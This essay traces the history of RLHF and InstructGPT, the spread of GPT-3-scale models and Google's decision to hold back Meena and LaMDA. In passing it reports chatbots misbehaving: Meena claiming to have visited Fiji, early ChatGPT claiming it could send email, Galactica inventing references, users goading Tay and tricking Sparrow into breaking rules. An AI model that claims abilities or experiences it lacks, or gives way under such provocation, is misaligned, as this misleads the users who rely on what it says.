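Reinforcement learning made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the lost performance by mixing ordinary next-token prediction on GPT-3's pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage, and labellers liked the answers about as much as before. InstructGPT still scored below GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. A laboratory that judged its models only by academic benchmarks could have rejected the method because of these results.

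The computing cost was no reason. Compute here is in petaflop/s-days.

| Training | Compute | Share of GPT-3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 pretraining | 3,640 | 100% |
| First stage, largest model | 4.9 | 0.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with the pretraining mix, largest model | 60 | 1.6% |

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' requests, more money spent on this kind of tuning would bring more than a larger model.

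### Anthropic's assistants

Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, worked on the same problem at the same time. In December 2021, Amanda Askell and her colleagues proposed language assistants as a way to study alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend. They tested simple methods and measured how the results changed with model size. They wanted an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these three aims also shaped the tests for InstructGPT. In April 2022 Anthropic described its own assistant trained with RLHF, and in September DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot also trained with it.

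Anthropic's work shows that a second company could do this by early 2022, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would have found the method independently. Askell had contributed to InstructGPT while at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, co-wrote the 2017, 2019 and 2020 papers.

### Was reinforcement learning necessary?

Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the model from the first stage of its training 73 percent of the time, so the later stages clearly helped. But those stages also used new human data, rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts, so the experiment doesn't show whether spending the same effort on more and better demonstrations would have helped as much. Stiennon and colleagues had wanted to make that comparison for summaries but couldn't afford it.

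WebGPT offers better evidence, because Nakano and colleagues used one reward model in two ways. When they used it to train a model with reinforcement learning, people preferred the result to the model trained on demonstrations alone 58 percent of the time. When they instead had the demonstration model write 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score, people preferred that answer to the demonstration model's usual one 68 percent of the time. Combining the two methods was hardly better than choosing among 64 answers, so the final system used no reinforcement learning. The gap between reinforcement learning and demonstrations had at first been larger, but much of it closed when they tuned the demonstration model more carefully.

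Writing 64 answers to every question is too expensive for a free chatbot with many users. Reinforcement learning builds the improvement into the model's parameters, so the model only has to write one answer. Still, the WebGPT results suggest that human comparisons mattered more than the algorithm that used them.

Some people argue that supervised training on good dialogues would have produced almost the same ChatGPT. ChatGPT also had a better base model than OpenAI's earlier models, was aimed directly at users instead of developers, and was open for anyone to try. Shortly before ChatGPT, OpenAI offered two related models, an older one with supervised tuning and a newer one with reinforcement learning, and informal comparisons found only a modest difference between them.

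The opposing argument is that human feedback gives developers more control over what a model says. Earlier public chatbots had embarrassed their makers by saying offensive things, and it is hard to write demonstrations for every way a user might provoke a model. With a reward model, labellers can judge whatever the model actually says. Average scores on ordinary requests would hardly show this benefit.

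Schulman, who led the work on ChatGPT, takes a position between the two. He told Patel that a single round of fine-tuning on human-written answers would not have been enough, because a model has trouble matching text it might never have produced itself. Several rounds in which people corrected the model's own answers could have come "pretty close", he said, but would have taken real work. He added that such a procedure looks a bit like reinforcement learning.

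One of Schulman's examples supports the case for supervised training. Early versions of the chatbot claimed they could send an email or call a car. The team added roughly 30 examples in which the assistant explained that it couldn't do such things, and the model then also disclaimed many other abilities it didn't have. He also thought the dialogue format made labelling easier, because people had a clear idea of how a helpful robot should talk, whereas "complete this text, but in a nice or helpful way" confused them.

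Later research kept the comparisons but removed reinforcement learning from the procedure. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes several such methods. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), dates from 2023 and trains the language model itself on the comparison loss. It replaces a separate reward model's score with β times the logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become since the start of training. The formula is simple enough that someone could have found it in 2019.

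The evidence suggests that a system like ChatGPT needed people to correct or compare the model's own answers, but did not need PPO. A laboratory without experts in reinforcement learning could have built a somewhat less reliable version. OpenAI had that expertise because it employed the people who had developed PPO.

### Five years from robots to customers

| Published | Model | Human judgements | Task |
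|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Networks for robots and games | 700 to 5,500 per task | Movement, Atari games |
| September 2019 | GPT-2, 774 million parameters | 5,000 to 60,000 per task | Style, summaries |
| September 2020 | GPT-3 style, up to 6.7 billion | 64,832 | Reddit summaries |
| December 2021 | GPT-3, up to 175 billion | 21,500 | Questions, with web search |
| Early 2022 | GPT-3, up to 175 billion | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | Customers' requests |

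For the first year and a half, no language model was worth tuning in this way. RLHF strengthens behaviour that a model already shows at least occasionally, and before GPT-2 no model could write a decent paragraph on an arbitrary subject. The paper by Ziegler and colleagues appeared only seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-2.

OpenAI spent most of the next year on labelling. Its 2019 summaries had failed because labellers rewarded the wrong thing, and correcting this required better instructions and closer contact with the labellers rather than faster chips.

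Moving from summaries to general requests took about another year and a half. It required a wide range of realistic prompts, but customers seldom sent GPT-3 plain instructions because it didn't follow them well, so OpenAI had labellers write the first prompts. It trained an early InstructGPT on demonstrations alone, offered it to customers, and used their requests to train later versions. Those requests made the data more realistic, but a laboratory without customers could have started the same way.

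Researchers' priorities also slowed progress. The papers of 2017 to 2020 present the method mainly as a way to give AI systems goals that are hard to specify, and as a step towards making more powerful systems safe. None of them proposes a general assistant as a product. Paul Christiano was an author of the 2017, 2019, 2020 and 2022 papers, so much of the work depended on a small group. Schulman, one of the company's leading experts in reinforcement learning, moved his team to language models only after GPT-3.

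The size of InstructGPT's smallest model suggests that some of this delay was avoidable. At 1.3 billion parameters, the model was slightly smaller than the full GPT-2 of February 2019, although OpenAI trained it on a much larger and more varied collection of text. In 2019 OpenAI already had a model of about the right size, the loss function for the reward model, and PPO. It still lacked reliable labels and a varied set of requests, both of which required people's time more than computing power.

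## The rival large models of 2020 to 2022

OpenAI was the first to train a language model as large as GPT-3, but by September 2022 at least twelve comparable models existed. Other developers might have built such models even if OpenAI had not, or they may have followed OpenAI's example.

The scaling laws are probably a case of multiple discovery, in which independent teams reach the same result at about the same time. OpenAI's researchers and Rosenfeld's team seem to have found similar formulas separately.

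A rival of GPT-3 can count as independent only if work on it began before OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020.

| Model and developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Training | Publication | Work before May 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing-NLG (Microsoft) | 17 billion | 157 billion | By February 2020 | February 2020 | Yes |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 300 billion | November to December 2020 | December 2021 | Yes, early work |
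| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 530 billion | 270 billion | Unknown | October 2021 | Smaller models only |
| PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | 780 billion | Ended around late 2021 | April 2022 | Smaller models only |
| PanGu-alpha (Huawei and partners) | 207 billion | About 40 billion | Ended around late 2020 | April 2021 | None known |
| HyperCLOVA (Naver, South Korea) | 204 billion | Unknown | October 2020 at the earliest | May 2021 | None known |
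| Jurassic-1 (AI21 Labs, Israel) | 178 billion | 300 billion | Ended around June 2021 | August 2021 | None known |
| OPT-175B (Meta) | 175 billion | About 300 billion | Ended around January 2022 | May 2022 | No, a copy of GPT-3 |
| BLOOM (BigScience) | 176 billion | 366 billion | March to July 2022 | July 2022 | No |

Several of the training dates are estimates. The token count for PanGu-alpha is calculated from an estimate of its compute, 5 × 10²² FLOP. That is only a sixth of GPT-3's compute, so PanGu-alpha was probably less capable than GPT-3 despite being similar in size.

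Of the rival models, only Turing-NLG came out before GPT-3. It had a tenth as many parameters and took about a twentieth of the compute. Microsoft, which built it, was also an investor in OpenAI and supplied its computers, so it was hardly an independent rival. Turing-NLG is good evidence that other companies were building larger versions of GPT-2, but it was too small to match GPT-3's results. OpenAI's 13-billion-parameter model, the closest in size to Turing-NLG, did much worse than GPT-3 on several tasks.

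Gopher is the best candidate for an independent discovery. Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, recalled that DeepMind began to scale up language models soon after he arrived, for research on communication and alignment. But he said GPT-3 "did add an organizational push", and DeepMind trained Gopher only after the GPT-3 paper came out. Irving may also have known something about OpenAI's plans when he left.

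The other developers have weaker claims. Microsoft, Nvidia and Google had all trained smaller language models before May 2020, but there is no sign that any of them had planned one of GPT-3's size. Naver installed its supercomputer in October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper. Jurassic-1 and BLOOM, with 178 and 176 billion parameters, are so close to GPT-3's 175 billion that their developers almost certainly used GPT-3 as a template.

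### How GPT-3 spread

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* is the most detailed account of who followed OpenAI and how. Ben Cottier spent about 500 hours on the study, mostly in 2022. He compiled case studies of nine models, including GPT-3, and interviewed or wrote to about 30 experts, 17 of whom had worked on large language models.

Cottier calls a model GPT-3-like if it is dense, meaning that every token passes through all the parameters, and took an amount of compute comparable to GPT-3's or greater. In practice he set the limit at 10²³ FLOP, a third of GPT-3's total. He distinguished four ways in which such a model, or the knowledge behind it, can reach a new developer:

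- Open publication: the original developer lets others have it.
- Replication: someone trains a new model of the same design, with scores within 2 percent of the original's.
- Incremental research: someone makes a fairly small change to a known method and gets a similar or better result.
- Multiple discovery: someone else has the same idea independently.

Until May 2022, developers usually produced GPT-3-like models through incremental research. Cottier found nine models built this way, and none of their developers had made the trained parameters widely available. Gopher was the first model to outperform GPT-3, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Meta published OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3, two years after the paper. The table gives Cottier's estimates for Gopher and OPT-175B.

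| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Time from start of project to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |
| Compute for the final run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Compute for the whole project | $49 million | $6 million |

Cottier attributes part of the fall in cost to the A100 chip and part of the smaller effort to public software and research. But his figures for GPT-3 are probably too high, because they are based on the price of renting chips in the cloud. His 2024 study with colleagues used the purchase price instead and estimated the hardware cost of the whole GPT-3 project at about $4 million. Even the rental estimate of $5.3 million for GPT-3's final run is only about three times the cost of OPT-175B's.

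This matters for the study's main finding, that access to compute was the largest obstacle and expertise the second. Rethink Priorities estimates that an average project spent 16 times as much on compute as on salaries. In the 2024 study, which also counted company shares, staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the total cost. Expertise therefore accounted for more of the cost than Cottier first thought, although a group without millions of dollars still could not have trained such a model.

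The history of EleutherAI, an independent research collective that set out to copy GPT-3, supports both halves of the finding. EleutherAI spent none of its own money on computing. Google first lent it TPUs, which were not enough, and then CoreWeave, a young cloud company that wanted to test its hardware, provided free GPUs. In January 2022 EleutherAI finished a model of 20 billion parameters, well short of its goal. One of its main developers thought it would have had a 40 to 50 percent chance of copying GPT-3 if CoreWeave had offered more GPUs, so he was not certain that compute was the only thing missing.

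Cottier was 85 percent confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model of those two years came from a machine learning company with more than $10 million in capital, either alone or with a university or state body. In one such partnership, the AI company Hugging Face organised much of the work on BLOOM, and French research agencies paid about €3 million for the computing.

### The release of OPT-175B

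When Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022, open publication became the main way to get a GPT-3-like model. Researchers in universities, government and industry could apply for the trained parameters. Cottier estimated that about 1,000 people were eligible (range 200 to 3,000), while the core model teams he could count totaled 73 people. BLOOM followed in July, and anyone could download it.

But OPT-175B was a poorer copy than it first appeared. Its average score on 14 benchmarks was about 2 percent below GPT-3's, just within Cottier's limit for a replication, but people who used both models found it much worse. In January 2023 Cottier accepted this criticism and said he would probably no longer count it as a successful replication. If it doesn't count, copying GPT-3 took more than two years, even though OpenAI had published its design.

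### What papers, code and staff passed on

The developers of all nine models in the case studies published the architecture and training settings. Rethink Priorities estimates that not having to search for these settings saves a later developer about 8 percent of the compute needed to copy a model like GPT-3. EleutherAI probably saved about a month by adopting GPT-3's settings.

Developers shared code less freely. OpenAI did not release the software it had used to train GPT-3. Nvidia later provided an alternative, Megatron-LM, which Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and BigScience all built on. Cottier estimates that the lack of ready-made training code still delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta by about two weeks. He uses the term "diffusion cascade" for the gradual process in which each published dataset, program or smaller model makes it easier to reproduce a large model whose owner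 keeps it private.

Some knowledge also spread when people changed companies. Irving went to DeepMind, and David Luan, who had led engineering at OpenAI, went on to lead Google's work on large language models. What they brought with them is hard to measure. Both companies already had experts in training large networks, so neither depended on newcomers for basic skills.

Google and DeepMind learned from GPT-3 that such a model worked. Rethink Priorities concludes that both already had the engineers, data and computing power to build one, but hadn't realised how useful it would be or how reliably models would improve with size. GPT-3 was more than ten times larger than any earlier neural network, and, as *The Scaling Hypothesis* points out, the benefits of size had not begun to run out. Rivals could learn this by reading the paper or trying the model, without access to its code or parameters.

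Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the most important factor in speeding up its rivals, ahead of sponsored computing and free software. Most of the publicity came after the paper, when people began posting examples of GPT-3's output on Twitter. OpenAI had tried to limit the attention. It wrote the paper in a restrained style and, by Cottier's estimate, held it back for about four months, partly to delay the spread of such models. But publishing the result inevitably showed competitors that the approach worked.

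Compute was therefore the main obstacle for EleutherAI and universities, while Google and DeepMind had the compute but mainly lacked a reason to use it this way.

### Why DeepMind was not first

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, has since said that he misjudged language models. He had long thought that a system could not understand the world from text alone, and that it would need to act in the world, or at least a simulated one, to connect words with things. Someone who had read all of Wikipedia, he reasoned, would know a great deal but not what it feels like to lift a glass. He now thinks that language conveys more of this experience than he had assumed, and that models also get some of it from human feedback.

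Hassabis had also assumed that human behaviour was so varied that the internet could record only a tiny part of it, in which case a model trained on all that text would have been disappointing. But about 14 trillion words seem to cover most of that variety.

Hassabis gave this explanation after ChatGPT came out, so hindsight may have made his reasons tidier. But DeepMind's original business plan already listed the idea that language is intelligence expressed among "mistaken yet highly influential hypotheses". The company therefore shared his doubts about language from the start, and they help explain why it put so much effort into games and simulations.

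DeepMind's attitude to engineering also helps explain why it didn't build GPT-3. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, quotes Mallaby's account that Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence". The former employee similarly blamed DeepMind's preference for new algorithms and clear targets, and adds in *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?* that OpenAI had more to gain from a gamble because many people in 2019 thought it lacked a clear focus. DeepMind had already succeeded in Go and was doing well with its own approach.

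DeepMind still worked on language models, and began scaling them up in late 2019, but it gave the work a lower priority than OpenAI did. After GPT-3 changed that, DeepMind moved quickly and trained Gopher in 920 hours. It then published nothing about the model for a year. Cottier estimates that nine months of this delay were avoidable, and they arose partly because DeepMind did not want such a powerful model to spread. An outsider judging by publication dates would have thought DeepMind was 19 months behind OpenAI.

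Google Brain had a different problem, which was how it allocated chips. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper, was talking about trillion-parameter models as early as 2017. In the Latent Space interview *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, Luan says that Google should have given Shazeer half of its TPUs. Instead, researchers received credits and used them to bid for chips. Anyone who wanted to run a very large job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to pause their own work.

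So a company could have ample compute while none of its researchers could get enough for one big model. Luan helped run OpenAI, so he has an interest in crediting its focus, but he also saw Google's system from the inside. His account fits Cottier's estimate that Google took about 18 months after the GPT-3 paper to produce a better model, PaLM, while DeepMind took seven.

### Due anyway, or brought forward?

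Luan expected OpenAI and Google to arrive at the same kind of model independently. While OpenAI was scaling up GPT-3, he woke up every day worried that Shazeer would finish first and that OpenAI was merely duplicating Google's research. He had good reason to worry, but Google was not building such a model.

His fear is better evidence of what seemed likely at the time than anything people said later. According to Gwern, researchers were saying within half a year of the paper that they had predicted GPT-3 all along, and a year and a half after that they treated its results as boringly obvious.

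Cottier tried to work out when people would have expected a model with GPT-3's compute if they had known nothing about it. He combined three estimates:

| Basis | Expected date | Months after May 2020 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average growth in training compute | June 2022 | 25 | 30% |
| The same trend, allowing for models ten times above it | July 2020 | 2 | 50% |
| The view of one researcher at an AI safety laboratory | May 2021 | 12 | 20% |

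The weighted average is

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months

which makes GPT-3 about 11 months early. The result depends heavily on the weights, which are Cottier's judgement, because the three estimates lie almost two years apart. Models ten times above the trend had appeared before, among them Google's chatbot Meena, so GPT-3's compute was unusual but not without precedent.

His best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up work on large language models at both DeepMind and Google by six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months.

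This is a different quantity from the seven months DeepMind took to match GPT-3. A short gap between two models can mean that the second developer was nearly finished when the first published, or that a capable developer can catch up quickly once it knows what to build. Only in the first case would the second model have appeared at about the same time without the first model.

DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020. If GPT-3 sped up that work by six months, DeepMind would have finished in June 2021 without it, 13 months after the GPT-3 paper. Cottier's full range puts that date between January 2021 and June 2022, or 8 to 25 months after the paper. This assumes that DeepMind would still have been the first rival to finish a comparable model.

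Another of Cottier's estimates implies an earlier date. He thinks that if OpenAI had published neither the GPT-3 paper nor the scaling laws, about six months would have passed before anyone else either built a model with GPT-3's abilities or discovered the laws. Counting from May 2020, that would be November 2020, when DeepMind was only starting to train Gopher, even with GPT-3 as encouragement. The estimates are compatible only if the other developer would have discovered the laws before building the model. That is plausible, because Rosenfeld and colleagues had already published a similar formula, and small experiments are enough to find one.

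No other laboratory is known to have been training a model of GPT-3's size in May 2020, so GPT-3 was not strictly a case of multiple discovery. But DeepMind had begun to scale up, Shazeer wanted to, and several companies could afford it. Without OpenAI, a model like GPT-3 would probably have appeared in 2021 and almost certainly by the end of 2022. OpenAI brought it forward by about a year because it was willing to devote its limited compute to one large language model.

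## Google's Meena and LaMDA, and other chatbots held back

In January 2020, four months before OpenAI published GPT-3, Google described a chatbot called Meena that could talk about almost any subject. Its successor, LaMDA, took more compute to train than GPT-3. Before ChatGPT came out, the public could not try Meena and could try LaMDA only in a restricted trial that began in August 2022.

### Meena

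In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues trained Meena to predict the next message in a conversation from up to seven earlier ones. They used 40 billion words of public social media conversations, more than eight times as much text as GPT-2 was trained on. Meena had only 2.6 billion parameters, but training it took a great deal of compute because it went through the text 164 times. By the later Chinchilla rule, the same compute would have suited a model of about 30 billion parameters trained on ten times as much text.

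To score the chatbot, crowd workers talked with it about anything they liked for 14 to 28 turns. For each reply, they marked whether it made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. If someone says they love tennis, "That's nice" makes sense but would fit dozens of other conversations, while a reply about Roger Federer is specific. The specificity rating is needed because a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70 percent of the time. The final score is the average of the percentage of replies that made sense and the percentage that were specific.

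| | Average of sensible and specific replies |
|---|---|
| People | 86% |
| Meena, final version | 79% |
| Meena, basic version | 72% |
| Mitsuku, a chatbot with hand-written rules | 56% |
| Cleverbot, an older public chatbot | 56% |
| DialoGPT, a Microsoft model similar to GPT-2 | 48% |

Both versions of Meena generated 20 candidates for each reply and chose the most probable. Most of the final version's seven-point gain came from a simple rule that discarded candidates repeating an earlier message. Without it, about a third of conversations became repetitive towards the end, including one in which Meena kept answering that it would love to go to Japan.

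Adiwardana and colleagues also found that people gave higher scores to versions of Meena with lower perplexity, and that perplexity explained 93 percent of the variation in scores. They concluded that better next-token prediction alone might be enough for a chatbot to match the human score. This was another argument for scale, published in the same month as OpenAI's scaling laws.

But the score measured how human a chatbot seemed, not how useful it was. In a conversation about Fiji, Meena claimed to have been there once, and the crowd workers marked the reply sensible and specific. OpenAI later had to train ChatGPT not to make similar claims, such as having sent an email. Adiwardana and colleagues acknowledged that their fixed set of test conversations included no arithmetic or demanding factual questions.

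### LaMDA

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented LaMDA at the company's annual conference on 18 May 2021. According to Tech Brew's *Google I/O included a conversation with Pluto* (2021), LaMDA played the dwarf planet Pluto in one conversation and a paper aeroplane in another. Google hoped to use it in Assistant, Search and its office software, Workspace (9to5Google, 2023).

In January 2022, *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) gave the technical details of the model, a decoder-only transformer with 137 billion parameters. Half its training data was dialogue from public forums. The rest was mostly web pages, Wikipedia and documents about programming, so LaMDA, unlike Meena, was a general language model before any tuning. The dataset had 2.81 trillion tokens, but training covered only 430 to 770 billion, depending on which published figures one uses.

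LaMDA's training run took 3.55 × 10²³ operations, 13 percent more than GPT-3's. Google used 1,024 TPU v3 chips for 57.7 days, the same number and type as for Meena. Better software had raised the speed of each chip from 42 to 69 trillion operations per second. At Meena's speed the run would have taken 95 days, so Google could have done it with the hardware it had in 2019.

Thoppilan and colleagues then had crowd workers hold thousands of conversations with LaMDA and label its replies. For quality, the labels recorded whether a reply was sensible, specific and interesting. For safety, they recorded whether it broke any of a list of rules, such as those against medical advice and slurs. The researchers fine-tuned LaMDA to predict these labels, so that the same model could write replies and score them. The program discards candidates with a low safety score and ranks the others by

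3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

If one reply has probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, and another has 0.8, 0.9 and 0.4, the first scores 3.1 and the second 3.7. The program sends the second, although it is slightly less likely to make sense. One version of WebGPT similarly used a reward model to choose among 64 answers. Google also used the scores to pick 800,000 good turns from the pretraining dialogues and fine-tuned LaMDA on them, but did not use reinforcement learning.

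Further fine-tuning taught LaMDA to use a search system, a calculator and a translator. Crowd workers created the training examples by looking up LaMDA's claims with the same tools and rewriting its replies. In one example of the model's use of search, it drafts a reply giving the tennis player Rafael Nadal's age as 31. It then writes a search query, gets 35, and corrects the draft before the user sees it.

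| Percent of replies | Before tuning | After quality and safety tuning | With search as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 80.2 | 92.8 | 92.3 |
| Specific | 49.8 | 77.1 | 79.0 |
| Interesting | 15.8 | 23.2 | 25.7 |
| Safe | 88.0 | 94.6 | 95.2 |
| Factual claims supported by a known source | 57.9 | 67.9 | 73.2 |

Fine-tuning took 64 chips for 36 hours, about 1/600 of the chip time used for pretraining. It also improved safety more than increasing the model's size did. A tuned model with 2 billion parameters gave safe replies 93.8 percent of the time, compared with 88.0 percent for the untuned model with 137 billion.

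### How close LaMDA was to ChatGPT

John Schulman of OpenAI doubts that Google had an unreleased equivalent of ChatGPT. He told Patel that Meena and LaMDA were more like base models specialised for chat. Judging by the examples in the papers, he thought that they were good at taking on a persona but "not so functional", and that they couldn't have helped him rewrite his code.

The LaMDA paper largely supports Schulman, though he is comparing a rival's work with his own. In the paper's tests, tuning raised the share of helpful replies from 18 to 65 percent when LaMDA played Mount Everest and from 31 to 57 percent when it played a music adviser. None of the quality labels measured whether LaMDA had done what the user wanted.

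The sample conversations also include practical requests, with mixed results. LaMDA gave a recipe for key lime pie and sensible first steps for repairing a washing machine. It wrote a short Python function to reverse a string, but its C++ version called a function LaMDA had not written. Asked how many apples remain if someone with 184,624 gives away 18,371, it answered 164,292 instead of 166,253. When the user reworded the question slightly, it answered 6.

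Google had most of what it needed to make LaMDA more useful. By September 2021, it had tuned one copy of the pretrained model for conversation and another, called FLAN, to follow instructions. But it had not combined the two kinds of tuning or collected the kind of everyday requests that OpenAI used for InstructGPT.

### Requests and refusals

The best account of what happened inside Google is Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report from March 2023. Much of it relies on unnamed current and former employees.

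Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, started Meena as a side project. When the paper came out in 2020, his team wanted a limited release like the one OpenAI had given GPT-2. According to Gaurav Nemade, then a product manager on the project, Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. Google had adopted those principles in 2018, after employees protested its work on a military drone project.

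Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper, joined De Freitas, and the project became LaMDA. The two asked Google to give outside researchers access, to build the chatbot into Google Assistant, and later to offer a public demonstration. The Assistant team ran experiments with LaMDA, but executives would not approve a public demonstration. Pichai personally asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay, without promising a release. They left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, which opened a service for talking to invented and historical characters in 2022. Shazeer later said they had decided they would "probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup."

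In May 2022 Google announced AI Test Kitchen, an app that would let small groups of registered users try LaMDA on a few narrow tasks, such as breaking a goal into steps. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, says the company had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at that month's conference but dropped the idea when his views began to cause controversy inside the company. In June he published conversations with LaMDA and claimed it was sentient. Google said his concerns had no merit and fired him for breaking its employment and data-security policies. The app opened to its first users in August.

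Lemoine's account is hard to check, and he has a stake in seeming important to the story. The affair can't explain the refusals of 2020 and 2021, which came before it. It may have made Google more cautious in the last months before ChatGPT, since it showed how strongly a fluent chatbot could affect even an engineer who worked with it.

### Four explanations for the delay

Google said at the time that it held its chatbots back because it feared they would give false or offensive answers, and its test results justified some concern. Even with search, more than a quarter of LaMDA's replies with factual claims had no known source. Almost 5 percent of its replies broke a safety rule, although the test used conversations in which people had tried to provoke it. About 500 million people used Google Assistant every month, so even a much lower error rate would have produced many bad answers a day.

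Yet these problems remained when Google changed course. The main change since 2022 was that Google had more to lose by waiting. On 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, it announced Bard, a chatbot that used LaMDA's technology. People who had tried tools built on LaMDA said the tools sometimes recommended restaurants that didn't exist. Google said it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect, because there was so much excitement about chatbots.

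The evidence that Google was protecting its search revenue is weaker. Fox Business reports that executives worried about the risk to Google's reputation and to search advertising, which brought in most of Alphabet's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022. Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened* retells this as a fear that the chatbot could hurt the advertising business. A chatbot might do so by replacing a page of links and advertisements with one answer, or just by making people trust Google less. But neither article names an executive who rejected a release for this reason. Google also refused a trial with a few hundred outside researchers, which couldn't have taken much traffic from Search.

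Serving cost would have been a serious obstacle to a full release. Before tuning, LaMDA wrote 16 candidates for each reply. If each has 50 tokens (an assumed figure) and each token takes two operations per parameter, one reply takes

2 × (1.37 × 10¹¹) × 50 × 16 ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁴ operations

One reply a day for each of Assistant's 500 million users would then take 1.1 × 10²³ operations a day. Three days of replies would take as much computation as LaMDA's training run. This would occupy about 18,000 chips at the speed they reached in training, and the real number would be higher because chips work less efficiently when they generate text. By the same arithmetic, a trial with 10,000 people who each sent 20 messages a day would have needed fewer than ten chips, about as many as it takes just to hold the parameters. Cost was therefore a good reason to keep LaMDA out of Assistant, but not to refuse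 a small trial.

Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in a talk at Stanford (Stanford eCorner, *Sergey Brin (Google & Alphabet)*, 2025) that Google "for sure messed up" after the transformer paper by not taking it seriously enough and not investing enough in computing power. He said the company was also "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things."

Brin was looking back from December 2025, when chatbots were already a huge business. He had given up his management role in December 2019, a month before the Meena paper, so he may have had no part in the decisions about release. His point about fear agrees with what Nemade and others said in 2023. Underinvestment helps to explain why Google had no model like GPT-3 in 2020. But by 2021 Google had used more compute to train LaMDA than OpenAI had used for GPT-3, so a lack of investment in training can't explain why LaMDA stayed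 inside the company after that.

### What happened to other companies' systems

| System | Developer | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Microsoft | March 2016 | Public on Twitter, withdrawn within a day |
| BlenderBot 3 | Meta | August 2022 | Public in the United States, stayed online |
| First version of Claude | Anthropic | Summer 2022 | Not released at the time |
| Sparrow | DeepMind | September 2022 | Described in a paper, not released |
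| Galactica | Meta | November 2022 | Public, withdrawn after three days |

Tay worried some of the people at Google who knew about Meena. Users had goaded it into supporting Adolf Hitler, among other things. Tay was a limited guide to LaMDA's risks, because it learned from users' messages while online, whereas a conversation with LaMDA did not change the model. Google had also added safety filters. Still, Tay had shown that people would try to make a large company's chatbot say something terrible.

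Meta's two releases in 2022 gave Google little reason to be less cautious. BlenderBot 3 repeated conspiracy theories and insulted Meta's chief executive, and Meta was mocked but suffered no lasting damage. Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers, fared worse. Meta had presented it as a tool for scientists, but it wrote convincing articles with false claims and invented references. Meta took down the public demo less than two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

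DeepMind built Sparrow on Chinchilla and trained it with human feedback to follow a set of rules and support its answers with search results. People who tried to trick it still got it to break a rule 8 percent of the time. Anthropic held back its assistant, Claude, in 2022 even though it had none of Google's commercial reasons to do so, with no search business or famous brand to protect. It wanted to do more safety testing and did not want to speed up a race between AI companies.

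### What caution cost

Google could have released a chatbot for entertainment 18 months before ChatGPT, in May 2021, when it showed LaMDA on stage. It could have run a small trial of Meena more than a year earlier.

A system that could also handle everyday work would have taken longer. By September 2021 Google had LaMDA and had tested instruction tuning on the same base model. If it had then needed six to nine months to collect realistic requests, combine the two kinds of tuning and test the result, it could have released a ChatGPT-like system between March and June 2022. On this estimate, caution delayed Google by five to nine months. The figure could be lower, because without a public trial Google might not have learned which requests mattered, and LaMDA's weakness in arithmetic and code might have taken longer to fix.

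Google's decision not to put LaMDA into Search or Assistant in 2021 was reasonable. The model made up facts, nobody had shown that people wanted a general chatbot, and Google had more to lose than a start-up. Events in February 2023 showed that some of these risks were real. Microsoft had to limit the length of conversations with its new Bing chatbot after users reported disturbing replies, and Alphabet's shares fell sharply after Bard made a factual mistake in a Google advertisement.

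Google's refusal to run a small trial is harder to defend. OpenAI had given selected developers access to GPT-3 from mid-2020, so by 2021 Google could see that it was possible to offer an unreliable language model to a limited group without a disaster. A trial with a few thousand people would have cost little and shown Google what users wanted from a chatbot.

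## From the GPT-3 API to Copilot and ChatGPT

OpenAI worried about misuse too, but it kept releasing its models to gradually larger groups of people, starting with GPT-2 almost four years before ChatGPT.

### GPT-2 in four stages

In February 2019 OpenAI published only the smallest version of GPT-2. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at the company, told Digital Trends that OpenAI planned to release one size, see what happened, and release the next "if things look good". The full model followed on 5 November, according to ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019). The credibility score in the table is the average rating, out of 10, that people gave each model's text in a Cornell University survey.

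| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The last step raised the score by only 0.19, which made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. The company had also seen no strong evidence of misuse, although it admitted it couldn't know of every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that misuse was possible by fine-tuning GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI built a program that recognised about 95 percent of the full model's output, but did not consider it accurate enough to use alone.

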